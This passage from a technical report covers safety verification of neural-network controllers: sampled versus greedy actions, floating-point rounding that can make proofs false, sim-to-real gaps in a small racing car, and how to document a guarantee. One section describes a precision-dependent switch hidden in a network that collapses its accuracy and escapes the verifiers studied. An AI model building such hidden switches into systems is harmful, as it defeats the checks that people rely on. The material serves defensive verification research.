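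Some methods combine the two kinds of check. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a network verifier to find which actions an aircraft collision-avoidance network might choose in each region of states. A model checker then uses those actions to bound the probability of failure. The bound covers the network's rare decisions but still depends on the model's probabilities.

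### Greedy and sampled actions

A policy that draws its accelerations from a normal (Gaussian) distribution can draw values arbitrarily far from the mean. At 11.2 m and 10 m/s, the envelope permits accelerations up to 0.97 m/s². A policy with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² exceeds that limit in about 6 of every 10,000 draws. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 m/s² lowers this to about 6 in ten million, but no positive standard deviation lowers it to zero. A proof about every possible draw can therefore succeed only in states where the envelope permits every acceleration the car can produce.

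Even if the draws are limited to the car's physical range of −5 to 2 m/s², they can still include an acceleration of 2 m/s², which is unsafe at 11.2 m. One solution is to install the greedy policy, which always uses the mean, and prove that the mean is safe. Another is to discard draws that are more than, for example, 0.5 m/s² from the mean and prove that the whole remaining range is safe. For a closing car, more acceleration always requires more room, so the verifier only has to check the mean plus 0.5 m/s². At the braking boundary, the network's mean must then be −5.5 m/s² or lower, so that the physical limit turns every remaining draw into full braking.

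The earlier example with five actions showed that a proof for the greedy action does not cover sampled ones. Tests with sampled actions don't cover the greedy policy either. Suppose that at every gap below 40 m, a network assigns a 45% probability to full braking and 55% to coasting. A car that samples its actions brakes at 2.25 m/s² on average. From a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs about 23 m to stop closing, so it almost always avoids a crash. With the same network, a greedy car always coasts, so it always crashes.

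### Rounding

The inventory of changes included the number format because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the car's computer rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can make a proof false. They darkened an image until a verifier could only just prove that no small change to its pixels would alter the network's classification. They then took the small change that came closest to altering the classification and added tiny random variations. When the network ran in the software library PyTorch, rounding errors made it misclassify some of these images. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so each needed its own search for such images.

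*No Soundness in the Real World* describes a more deliberate attack that hides a switch in a network. One unit computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and the result determines how the rest of the network behaves. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. None of the eight verifiers in the study detected the switch.

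A second network had a switch that depended on the order of addition. Its accuracy was 98.11% in seven combinations of software, processor type and number of images processed together, and 0.11% in another. Four of the eight verifiers missed this switch, and the paper attributes the other four's success to luck. The paper suggests that a verifier could give sound results if the deployed computer always adds in the same known order and the verifier exactly reproduces that order and the computer's precision and rounding.

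Networks without a planted switch are much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in three ordinary image classifiers. He found them only for changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, measured as the distance between images, and found none for changes of the usual size, up to 0.3. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at distances thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers.

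Murray then added a large constant to each unit in one network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in a computer the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. At the usual size, the search now refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. Two other networks with the same kind of alteration had 204 and 370 false certificates.

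Engineers who train their own policy can compare it with Murray's ordinary networks, so rounding should worry them mainly if they use low-precision numbers or the proof has almost no margin. A network from an untrusted supplier needs more caution.

Checking the deployed code directly would avoid the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic, but the tools for this are not ready. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest.

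A more practical approach is to bound the rounding error and require the proof to tolerate an error of that size. Murray's own certifier does this for classifiers. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber and colleagues do it for controllers, then generate fixed-point code whose error stays within the bound. But an existing cruise-control envelope left no room for errors in the controller's output, so they had to change it before they could prove a network safe.

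The car's envelope has the same weakness at the braking boundary. The engineers can allow for an error of 0.01 m/s² by calculating stopping distances with braking of 4.99 m/s² instead of 5. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this adds 2 cm to the gap the car needs.

### A racing car in a real hallway

A model can differ from reality by far more than a rounding error. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues tested this in *Case Study* (2020) with a small racing car that drove through a hallway with a right-angled turn. A network chose the steering angle from 21 distances, which a LiDAR sensor measured with laser beams. They trained 12 such networks. For ten of them, they proved that the modelled car would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. They stopped the other two checks after ten hours without a proof.

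They then drove the real car ten times with each network, first with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and then with the hallway unmodified. A shiny surface can deflect a laser beam so that the car receives a reading as if nothing were there. The model did not include this fault. In the table, a safe run is one in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
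|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Six trained with the DDPG algorithm | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Six trained with the TD3 algorithm | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The first two rows cover all 12 networks, as do the last two. The two networks without a proof did at least as well as the others, so the comparison between networks doesn't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in the covered hallway. The cars did mostly drive safely when the hallway resembled the model. The remaining crashes came from LiDAR faults that the covers had not eliminated, so they don't contradict the proofs.

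In the unmodified hallway, the choice of training algorithm mattered more than whether a proof existed. The DDPG and TD3 networks had been almost equally safe with the surfaces covered, so neither the proofs nor those first runs showed how differently the two networks would react to missing readings.

Once the researchers knew about the fault, they simulated it by removing five laser readings at random near the turn, then tested four of the networks again. The networks drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten real runs each in the unmodified hallway. The researchers could not train a network that tolerated the fault, but engineers can at least add a known fault to the model and repeat the check.

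More recent results are mixed. Cao and colleagues added random errors of about 5% to the simulated sensors and 1% to the actuators while training their very small networks. They report that the networks then safely controlled a real pole on a cart and a real drone without further training. But *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) warns that the best policy in simulation may not be the best on the track. The paper separates errors in physics, sensing and computer timing, and stresses that they interact. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (2025), a survey of work with the same type of small car, adds that reinforcement learning can overfit to a simulator's simplifications, such as missing sensor noise or crude contact between tyres and road.

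### Writing down the claim

A guarantee for a trained policy needs at least the five parts listed at the beginning of this report. The engineers should also record how the policy picks its actions, how they checked it and what they left out. The table does this for a car policy that has passed an envelope query and a test on a track.

| Item | As a proof | As a statistical bound |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file | Weights, input scaling and number format, with a checksum | The same file |
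| Action rule | Greedy, within −5 to 2 m/s² | The same rule |
| Model or test setting | Constant speed ahead, exact radar, acceleration within 0.01 m/s² of the command, a decision every 0.1 s | The real car on a dry track, behind a car that repeats recorded traffic speeds |
| Starting states | Every gap p up to 100 m and closing speed v from −20 to 20 m/s with p > v²/9.98 | Random gaps of 20 to 50 m and closing speeds of 0 to 10 m/s, all equally likely |
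| Horizon | Unlimited, while gap and speed stay in the checked range | 60 seconds |
| Property | The gap stays above zero, including between decisions | No contact with the car ahead |
| Method | Envelope proof and a sound network verifier, with version and settings | 459 independent runs, planned in advance, without a failure |
| Bound | No violation | A violation in at most 1% of runs |
| Confidence | Not applicable | 99% |
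| Exclusions | Braking by the car ahead, brake and radar faults, late decisions | Rain, ice, other traffic, other starting states, deliberate provocation |
| Fallback | The baseline takes over outside the checked range | Switched off during the tests |

The proof shows that, in the stated model, this policy never lets the gap reach zero while the gap and speed stay in the checked range. The tests support, with 99% confidence, the separate claim that the policy hits the car ahead in at most 1% of runs like those on the track. The engineers should not combine these claims into "never crashes, with 99% confidence", because the 99% accounts for luck in the test runs and is not the probability that the proof's model is right.

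The checksum has to identify the file that the verifier checked, after any export. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a way to check networks in the proof assistant Lean, attaches its guarantee to the exact network checked, not to the script that trained or exported it.

The guarantee should also be precise about timing. The proof assumes a decision every 0.1 s, and an average of 0.1 s would not satisfy that assumption if some decisions came late. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* recommends publishing the hardware, the control rate and the full distribution of delays.

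If the fallback was active during the tests, the bound applies to the policy and fallback together. It no longer applies if someone later removes the fallback.

The engineers may also want to include performance, since a car that always brakes would satisfy both safety claims. They could follow Cao and colleagues, whose guarantee limits the probability that a random run either breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a stated minimum reward.

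### When a changed model needs a new assessment

Regulators also distinguish between planned and unplanned changes. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval rules. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned updates and how the maker will test each one. Changes within an authorised plan don't need a new submission. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, classes a change to a certified design as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, including the aircraft's operational characteristics.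 A retrained flight controller would rarely meet that condition, because retraining is meant to change how the aircraft behaves.
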